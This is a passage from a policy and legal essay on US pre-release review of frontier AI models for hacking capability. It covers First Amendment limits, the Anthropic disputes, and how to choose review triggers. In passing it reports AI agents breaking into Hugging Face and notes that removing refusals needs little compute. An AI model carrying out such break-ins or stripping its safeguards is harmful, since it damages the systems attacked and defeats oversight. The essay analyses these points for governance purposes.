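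A developer would argue that the law singles out information about one subject, computer security. Salib accepts that officials may have to read an output to know whether it contains an attempt to hack a power plant. He thinks intermediate scrutiny can still apply, because the Supreme Court once let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open on the grounds that the city was worried about crime, not the films. But in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court said that a law that distinguishes by content on its face gets strict scrutiny even if its motive is harmless. *Corley*, which predates *Reed*, gave more weight to the government's purpose.

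The government's position would also weaken as a rule extended beyond hacking. The August framework reportedly covers "national-security risks" in general. If those include explaining how to make a biological weapon, the danger comes from what a person learns by reading the answer, and the government would find it much harder to claim that the rule is unrelated to content.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a rule limited to hacking would probably meet most of the O'Brien conditions. Congress can regulate a national software market, and protecting hospitals and power grids is clearly an important interest. It is less certain that the rule would reduce the harm. In *Junger*, Martin noted that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly. The Hugging Face break-in was real, but it came mainly from an unreleased model, which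 a rule about releases would not cover. A developer could also point out, as Anthropic did in June, that other available models can do the same thing.

Delaying a model's release would burden everyone who wants to use it for something other than hacking. A 30-day wait is easier to defend against this objection than an order with no end date. A rule that held back only the hacking functions would be even easier to defend, if a developer could reliably separate them from the rest of the model. This is doubtful because users might find ways to bypass the restriction.

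Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that milder measures, such as better filters, identity checks or a head start for defenders, would not work. It would probably struggle to show this, though it does sometimes win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted to help the groups only through speech.

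Salib warns that if outputs are protected speech, the government will often be able to punish dangerous ones only when they are intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. He may be overstating the problem, because the judges in *Corley* cited decisions that denied protection to people's instructions for building a bomb and for breaking the tax laws. If the government can punish some human instructions for committing crimes, it doesn't need to prove that AI outputs aren't speech before it can restrict a model that writes working attacks. Salib advises the Center for AI Safety and Barthold works for a technology trade association, so both have reasons to make the question of whether the First Amendment applies sound decisive.

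The Supreme Court may soon take up part of that question. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey first chose not to respond, but filed its opposition on November 25 after the justices asked for a response, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The petition is still pending, and the Court turns down most petitions.

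A ruling in that case could change the legal status of model weights, which are the closest to code. It might not settle whether a model's answers are speech, whether *Moody* extends to training a model, or whether cutting off a server violates the rights of the people who use it. No court has decided any of those questions or what level of scrutiny applies to a rule about hacking ability.

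## When does review of a model become unlawful censorship?

Even if the First Amendment protects at least some releases of AI models, the government could still test a model that a developer offers, warn the public about it and ask the developer to delay its release. It could probably also require a short delay, if the law set clear criteria and a judge could quickly overrule the officials. Review becomes censorship when officials can block a release indefinitely on their own authority, back a request with a threat, or use security as a pretext for punishing a company's views. By that standard, Executive Order 14409 is lawful as written, but the June order against Anthropic would be hard to defend.

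### Stopping a publication in advance

American judges are more suspicious of a prior restraint, which blocks speech before publication, than of punishment afterward. A restraint keeps the public from ever seeing the material, and officials can impose it without convincing a jury that anyone committed a crime. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and a prosecutor used it against Jay Near's antisemitic weekly, which accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4, though the officials could still sue Near for libel after he published. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the government could still block publication in a few exceptional cases, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

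In 1971, the government tried to use the wartime exception to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers, fifteen days after a judge first stopped the Times. The exact test is uncertain because the justices wrote so many separate opinions, but lawyers often cite Justice Stewart's, which called for proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

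The government would rarely have such proof about a cyber-capable model, because the damage would depend on what attackers chose to do with it and how well their targets defended themselves. GPT-5.5, for example, had been on sale for months without causing a catastrophe.

A better precedent for the government is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war.

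Officials could make a similar argument about a model that saves attackers years of training. But Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly authorised such injunctions, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. Few cyberattacks would be as destructive as a hydrogen bomb. After about six months, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled on Warren's decision. Anthropic could have cited this outcome in June, when it found that eight other models could write the exploit that had alarmed officials.

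### What a licensing system needs

Judges reviewed the restraints on the Pentagon Papers and the Progressive article while those restraints were in force. In a licensing system, by contrast, an official decides first, and the publisher may never get to court. The Supreme Court set the conditions for such systems in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland convicted him, though it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

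The justices overturned the conviction without forbidding states to look at films in advance. Instead, they required three safeguards:

- **A short deadline.** Within a brief, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court. Any restraint before the judge rules can only preserve the status quo.
- **The burden on the censor.** The censor has to start the court case and prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
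- **Prompt court review.** A judge must reach a final decision quickly.

Justice Brennan explained that a censor, whose job is to censor, is likely to give free speech less weight than a court would. A cinema owner who would have to pay for a long lawsuit may also accept the censor's decision. An AI company whose competitors release new models every couple of months is under at least as much pressure to accept a reviewer's decision.

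*Freedman* doesn't strictly apply to Executive Order 14409, because the order restrains nobody. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it "light-touch" in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). But if a court decided that the review system was compulsory in practice, the system would pass only part of the *Freedman* test.

The 30-day limit on government access would help. In a 1971 case about obscene imports, the Supreme Court allowed customs officials 14 days to go to court and the judge 60 days to decide, so a month to examine a complicated model isn't obviously too long. But the order doesn't say what happens if officials are still worried on day 30, and it doesn't limit how long the model can be restricted to selected partners.

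The order does worse on the other two safeguards. Officials don't have to prove to anyone that a model is dangerous, and the developer can't appeal. These gaps would matter a great deal if officials could make the developer wait.

Commerce's June order made Anthropic wait, and it fails all three parts of the test. It had no end date, Commerce didn't have to prove anything to a judge before the order took effect, and courts have little power to review export decisions. In its withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*, the encryption case, the court objected to export rules with similar defects. That opinion is a detailed guide to how a court might treat the next such order.

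### Vagle's proposal

Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with a licensing law. Vagle argued in Lawfare in October that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. He thinks this is a "critical window" for regulating model weights. Thorlin (2026) warns in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings have left the government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

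Vagle's position has a practical advantage, because Congress doesn't have to guess whether the courts will classify weights as speech. A law with safeguards has a chance of surviving if they do, and the safeguards still protect developers from arbitrary officials if they don't.

*Freedman*'s safeguards would suit weights quite well. A developer would submit the model, and officials would have perhaps 30 days to approve it or ask a judge to block it. The developer couldn't publish the weights until the judge ruled, which is a reasonable way to preserve the status quo because nobody can recall a published file. The government would have to show what the model offers an attacker that existing tools don't, and it could present classified test results in a closed courtroom. If officials missed their deadline, the developer could publish.

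The main objection is that such a law would make blocking models seem legitimate. Few judges know much about exploits, and many would defer to the NSA, so a company could go through the whole procedure and lose because of evidence it had never seen. But the lack of a licensing law didn't protect Anthropic in June. If officials can already stop a company without a hearing, the company is better off with a law that provides a deadline and a judge, even if the judge tends to defer to the government.

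### When is a request a threat?

The August framework is supposed to be voluntary, so *Freedman* is of little use to a company that has agreed to wait, unless the company can show that it didn't really have a choice.

The Supreme Court first dealt with this problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books. The Court ruled 8–1 that this was censorship, because people don't lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats". It added that officials can sometimes consult distributors privately about what the law requires.

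In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) said that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go ahead. It held that officials can criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but can't use their regulatory power to suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the wording and tone of the message, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

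The available evidence about OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is mixed:

| What judges consider | Evidence about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Wording and tone | The government has not published its request. |
| Power | Commerce Secretary Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman twelve days after using export controls against Anthropic. |
| How OpenAI took it | In public, OpenAI called the limited release voluntary. Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. |
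| Consequences | An anonymous source said that Washington had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. No public record shows what would have happened if it had. |

This might be enough for OpenAI to survive an early motion to dismiss, which is all the NRA had to do in the Supreme Court. To win, OpenAI would probably need a message linking the delay to export controls or government contracts, notes showing that its executives feared an order, or proof that officials had drafted an order in case the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler's later remark to Congress about his export-control bureau's "tools" would be stronger evidence in a dispute over a future model.

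OpenAI would also have to show that the officials were trying to suppress speech. The Rhode Island commission disliked certain books, and Vullo allegedly wanted to punish a group for promoting guns. If officials worried only about GPT-5.6's ability to write exploits, a judge might ask whether they could lawfully have ordered the delay openly. If so, a warning that they would order it looks less like censorship.

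Customers who sued over a delayed model might lack standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about covid and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue, because they hadn't shown that the government was likely to cause the platforms to restrict their posts in future. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started before officials asked. GPT-5.6's customers could more easily blame the government, since OpenAI said the government had asked for the delay. But if they wanted a judge to forbid another delay, they would have to show that one was likely. The developer is therefore best placed to sue, but it also has the most to lose by antagonising officials who will examine its next model.

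### Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon

Anthropic took that risk in its other dispute with the administration. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

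Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the protected activity.

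The government had left unusually good evidence of its motives. Officials wrote in a memo that Anthropic had become a bigger risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and after the designation a senior official told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but ruled that it couldn't punish the company for criticizing the government.

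Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, thought Lin had underestimated the military's problem. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the Pentagon can't plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. But he agreed with her that citing national security shouldn't end judicial review.

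The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit. On September 25, that court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't perform national-security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

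The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which are much harder to explain as caution about a supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her interpretation of the narrower law before her. But the courts disagreed about when the government had to hear Anthropic's objections. Lin held that it should have done so before acting, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that urgency allowed the Pentagon to do so afterwards. That reasoning would help officials who want to block a model before hearing objections.

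The majority's reading of the 2018 law could also affect companies that have never quarrelled with the Pentagon. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Every AI developer does the same with its own models. In her dissent, Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. A developer with military contracts might therefore hesitate to refuse a request to delay a release, even if no official mentions the contracts.

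Neither ruling is final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that officials were expected to appeal Lin's. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was apparently still pending on November 20, when Samuel Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

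### The fear of political control

Critics of pre-release review worry that officials could use it to punish a company in the same way, with less publicity. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, they fear that the administration would block models it considers "woke" or trade approval for favours. Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought some worry was justified but was glad that the administration had begun to take dangerous models seriously. Lutnick, who signed the order that took Fable 5 offline, had shared the critics' suspicion a year earlier. When he renamed the government's AI testing unit in 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

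The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported Anthropic against the Pentagon by joining FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Six days after the June order, Noble and McSherry (2026) wrote for EFF in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that Trump's approach to AI safety was "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. In October, Cato's Juan Londoño (2026) argued more broadly in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that officials' power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers protected expression. He considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies.

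Judge Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon, but EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that she left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. During model review, a developer that publicly criticizes a request to weaken its restrictions therefore has a stronger free-speech claim than one that quietly refuses.

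Officials could also try to influence what a model values. Some developers write documents, often called constitutions, that describe how a model should behave, and use them in training. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, by Frazier and Nicolas McMullan (2026), calls these documents the most powerful place to influence a model's behaviour and argues that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. It cites growing federal interest in models' values, including a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in government. That order concerned what agencies buy, and the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. If officials made similar demands before a model could be sold to the public, they would be deciding which values Americans may hear from it.

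### Can security testing stay neutral?

Defenders of review reply that testing whether a model can break into a computer does not involve judging its opinions. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes this argument about a hypothetical bill, saying that a limit on sharing weights would be lawful because it targets the dangerous things weights make possible rather than anything they express. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code, which is much more expressive than weights.

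The reply is persuasive about the tests themselves, since a model's answers about the president don't affect its hacking score. The Supreme Court also requires fewer procedural safeguards for permit rules that ignore content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a rule requiring a permit for park events of more than 50 people. The city didn't have to go to court to justify each refusal, as a film censor would.

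Even that easier test requires standards clear enough to guide officials and let a judge check their decisions. Chicago's ordinance listed the grounds for refusal, gave officials at most 28 days to decide, and allowed appeals. The White House has published no standards for AI models, and the August framework reportedly leaves its main terms vague. If the framework became compulsory in this form, it would probably fail both the test for neutral permits and the *Freedman* test.

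Officials also make decisions that hacking test results can't settle. They choose when to act on a result, and in June they acted against Anthropic even though other public models could write the same exploit. They also help choose which customers get early access. A test score may justify giving a model to a small group first, but it doesn't explain why a particular hospital or newspaper was left out. An official who wanted to reward friends or punish critics could do so when choosing those customers, without changing the test.

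Published criteria for intervening and for rejecting partners would make favouritism harder to hide. Officials could keep the test questions secret but publish the score at which they will intervene, the grounds for rejecting a partner, and a rule that models with similar scores get similar treatment. They could also let a developer see its own results, and let a judge privately compare them with its rivals'. Anthropic won before Judge Lin partly because Trump and Hegseth had announced their motives on social media. If officials were more discreet, a company would need its rivals' scores to show that it was treated worse than a competitor with an equally dangerous model.

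## Should review cover every new version or only large jumps in ability?

Reviewing only large jumps in ability would cause fewer delays and make better use of scarce testers. But nobody knows how large a jump is until someone has tested the model, and a series of small gains can add up to a large one. A sensible compromise would be to run quick automated tests on every new version of a highly capable model, and to do a full review only when a version scores well above the last one officials fully reviewed.

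Executive Order 14409 counts any model above the classified threshold as a covered frontier model, whether it is a step-change model, much better at hacking than its predecessors, or an incremental update that differs little from them.

### What officials and companies have proposed

In early May the Trump administration was considering the broadest option, a formal government role in vetting "all new AI models before they hit the market", according to a New York Times report cited by Axios. The June order narrowed this to models above the threshold. Its text in the Federal Register uses the phrase "new AI models" without defining when an updated model counts as new. A company that has had one version reviewed therefore can't tell from the order whether officials expect to see the next.

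By August, officials had settled on reviewing closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities. People familiar with the framework told Axios that it would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Politico's sources, as cited by Semafor, said the vetting would cover only American developers' top-tier products and exempt cheaper software.

A state-of-the-art standard compares a model with its competitors rather than with its predecessor. A small update to the best model on the market would need review, while a company far behind could double its model's ability and stay exempt. This is reasonable to the extent that attackers will choose the best model they can get. But the standard rises whenever competitors improve, so a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could soon fall below it and still be able to take over a small company's network.

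The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar weakness. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

AI companies distinguished large improvements from small ones before the government took an interest. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that description if its "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements. Effective compute converts better performance into the extra computing power that would have produced it. Anthropic counted fine-tuning and similar improvements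 in calendar time because it could not measure their effect precisely.

Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release, but incremental updates only if their abilities had risen unexpectedly. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies.

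These policies also contained absolute thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without enough safeguards. Under the companies' policies, the size of a gain determined when to test, and the absolute threshold determined what to do about the result. Much of the confusion over step changes comes from using one number for both decisions, even though a small update can push a model over a dangerous threshold and a huge improvement can leave a weak model harmless.

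### The case for skipping small updates

Leading developers release models too often for a month-long review of each to be practical. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Claude Sonnet 5 at the end of June and, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Reviewing these three models one after another, at the full 30 days each, would have taken 90 days, but Anthropic released them within 45. Officials could review several models at the same time, but they would need more staff. By May, CAISI had averaged about two evaluations a month for the whole industry.

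Some updates also make a model safer, as Fable 5's new classifier did. If every change required a review, a fix like this could wait for weeks while customers kept using the flawed version. A developer might even hold its fixes until the next big model to avoid a second review.

Hacking tests give better answers when testers let a model work for longer, so officials who spread their testers' time over ten minor updates would learn less about the one model that worried them. Even thezvi, a newsletter that generally favours stricter rules, argues that the most capable models need regulation more than those well behind the frontier.

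All these arguments assume that officials can recognise a minor update. The developer can advise them, but it has a commercial reason to call every update minor. Its own staff may not know whether an update is minor, since one meant to improve a model's programming could also improve its hacking. Even a slight gain in reliability can let a model complete many more attacks.

### Version numbers

A version number is a marketing decision and a poor guide to ability. GPT-5.6 sounds like a minor revision of GPT-5.5, but the administration asked OpenAI to hold it back. While OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to selected partners and Fable 5 was still offline, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 to the public. Despite the new whole number, Anthropic presented Sonnet 5 as a cheaper and faster version of Opus 4.8. On the day of the release, thezvi called it "a relatively minor development" despite its number.

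Officials never published their reasons for the delay, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 was a large jump in ability. But the two releases show that officials who relied on version numbers would have reviewed the wrong model. They would also have missed Fable 5.2 in November, which was numbered as a minor update but ranked first in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's comparisons on the day it came out, according to Willison (2026). And if whole-number versions triggered a review, companies would stop using whole numbers.

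### A worked example

Suppose officials have fully reviewed a model that scored 62 out of 100 on a hacking test. Its developer then releases five more versions, which score 66, 70, 74, 78 and 82. The numbers are invented, but frequent, modest improvements are typical. The table shows which versions would get a full review under three rules.

| Score of new version | Gain over previous version | Gain over last reviewed model | Rule A: 10 points above previous version | Rule B: 10 points above last reviewed model | Rule C: any score of 60 or more |
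|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 4 | 4 | No | No | Review |
| 70 | 4 | 8 | No | No | Review |
| 74 | 4 | 12 | No | Review | Review |
| 78 | 4 | 4 | No | No | Review |
| 82 | 4 | 8 | No | No | Review |

Under Rule A, the model improves by 20 points without any review. A developer could avoid review on purpose by splitting one large improvement into several small releases.

Splitting an improvement across several versions doesn't avoid a full review under Rule B, because officials keep measuring from 62 until they carry out another one. The version that scores 74 triggers a full review and becomes the new baseline, so the next comes when a version reaches 84. However, the public gets the versions that score 70 and 82 without a full review, though each scores 8 points higher than anything officials have examined. A smaller margin would reduce that gap but require more reviews.

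Rule C covers every version. It is the closest to the June order, which sets an absolute threshold and doesn't mention gains. As models improve, nearly every new release by a leading company will exceed any fixed threshold, so the order could turn into a review of every version unless the NSA keeps raising the threshold. Raising it would mean that models officials once considered dangerous are released without review, which may be acceptable if defenders have caught up by then.

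Review still needs an absolute threshold for newcomers. If a company's first model scores 82, Rules A and B don't work because the company has no earlier model to compare it with.

Something similar has already happened with general ability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A 10-point rule that compared each version with its predecessor would have missed both updates, which gained 3 and 7 points, but it would have caught version 3.7 if measured from version 3.5.

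### How reliable are the measurements?

The worked example treats each score as exact, but a model's results vary from one run to the next. Suppose each score has a margin of error of 3 points, with 95% confidence, and the errors are independent. A gain is the difference between two scores, so its margin is larger, about 4.2 points. Under Rule B, a version that is truly 8 points better than the last reviewed model would have about an 18% chance of triggering a review by luck, and a version that is truly 12 points better would have the same chance of not triggering one.

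An error in the baseline matters more because it affects every later comparison. If the first model's true score was 59 but it scored 62 by chance, a later version would have to improve by 13 points to look 10 points better. Testers can reduce this risk by retesting the old model alongside each new one under the same conditions.

Errors of this size are realistic. On the general index published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. That range is almost 7 points wide, as large as the bigger of the two Sonnet gains on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the hacking trend was also very uncertain, even after public testing. An official with a month to test an unreleased model would probably know less.

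Equal gains in points may also be unequal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, so he thinks there is no sound basis for calling a model "a big leap" or a "small increment". He compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same size as the step from 115 to 130. He also points out that people design tests around the models they have, so two tests can show the same sudden rise because they share a flaw.

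If he is right, a 10-point rule means something different at 62 than at 82. The rule stops working near the top of the scale, since a model that scores 92 can't gain 10 more points. Officials would have to keep adding harder tasks, a problem AISI had already faced with Mythos Preview. They would also have to rescore the old baseline after each change to the test.

Lewis's objection is weaker against a test of a specific danger. Officials can tell that a model takes over a simulated network its predecessor couldn't without a universal scale of intelligence. For hacking, a rule based on newly completed attacks might be easier to defend than one based on points, though it would miss gradual improvement until an attack succeeded.

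Another problem for a rule about gains is choosing which earlier model to compare against. In Irregular's test of complete attacks, Claude Mythos 5 scored 7.5 points above Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, and 20.1 points above Opus 4.8. A rule with a 10-point threshold would therefore count Mythos 5 as a large jump over Opus 4.8 but not over Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is the natural comparison for a model that only trusted partners will get. For a public release, the better comparison is the strongest model already public, because the purpose is to find out what a new group of users will gain.

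### Counting computing power

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these measurement problems by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows roughly what this number will be before training starts, so nobody has to run a preliminary test to decide whether the model needs testing.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (practising tasks and strengthening whatever worked) or other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). So a developer can't stay under the limit by ending the first run early and doing the rest of the training later.

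Once a model qualifies under SB 53, the developer must publish a safety report when it releases "any new or substantially modified frontier model", according to the National Law Review. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these reports and only requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Because the duty is light, a broad trigger puts little burden on developers. The burden would be far greater if the same trigger required a 30-day government review.

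The EU set its threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This figure is a proxy for ability, so a developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

A compute threshold can miss capable models. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under SB 53, these would apparently not count as frontier models, no matter how well they could hack. The law also counts compute from later training, but that would not put them over the threshold. backslashN (2026)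 noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the figure already includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

The disclosure is limited evidence against compute thresholds. Kaplan said "most", and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, a limit of 10^26 would have covered the two models that Commerce restricted in June. But Nesov's estimates suggest that the limit would soon miss equally capable models. If Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and training methods have since become about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26, and further improvement in methods would bring such a model below the limit.

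Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that better models would come from ever larger pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it. A count of training operations doesn't include computing done after release.

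California's legislature foresaw that its definition would become outdated, and told the state's technology department to reassess it every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training or release, and that outsiders can verify. A computing-power threshold meets the first two criteria, but it is harder for outsiders to verify than lawmakers probably expected. Nesov had estimated that some of Anthropic's Opus models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he lowered his estimates after Kaplan's post. If a well-informed outsider can be that far off, a regulator would need the developer's own records. Outsiders can verify an ability threshold by testing the finished model, but nobody can run that test before the model exists.

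Some legislators have proposed a threshold based on spending instead. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. This would catch models that a compute threshold misses. For example, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But cost has the same basic weakness as computing power, because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, and the same money buys more ability every year.

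In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another early measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. He suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on this loss and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. The three Sonnet versions had almost the same loss despite their 10-point spread in ability. Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

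Both men were discussing how to slow AI development in general, not how to review models for hacking ability, but their exchange shows that even the companies with the best data have no early measurement that reliably predicts what a finished model can do. Officials can use a low compute threshold to decide which developers to watch, but someone has to test the finished model to find out whether it is a large jump in ability.

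### Changes that leave the weights alone

Under a "substantial modification" rule, officials would review a model again when its developer had changed it enough to make the old review unreliable. Such a rule needs no fixed number and could cover any kind of change, but it is vague. SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it. A company that adjusts its model every week would have to guess or ask which adjustments require a new review.

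The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life cycle, so the developer's duties continue from one version to the next. A different company that modifies the model takes on its own duties if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is clear, but it is a poor guide to danger because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power.

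Some of the most important changes don't alter a model's weights. A developer can give a model new tools, such as the ability to run code or search a network. It can also let the model work for longer, which made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests, or let many copies work together, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. A rule based on training compute or version numbers would miss these changes, even though any of them could make an earlier test result obsolete.

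Even the instructions can make a large difference to what a model does in a test. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2, which Willison quoted in November, recommends telling the model that it owns the code and will have to maintain it for a long time. In the company's tests on small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code in under 10% of runs without the sentence about ownership and in about 75% of runs with it. The model presumably had this harmless skill all along. A tester who leaves out the right sentence could easily record that a model doesn't do something it would do for a better-informed attacker.

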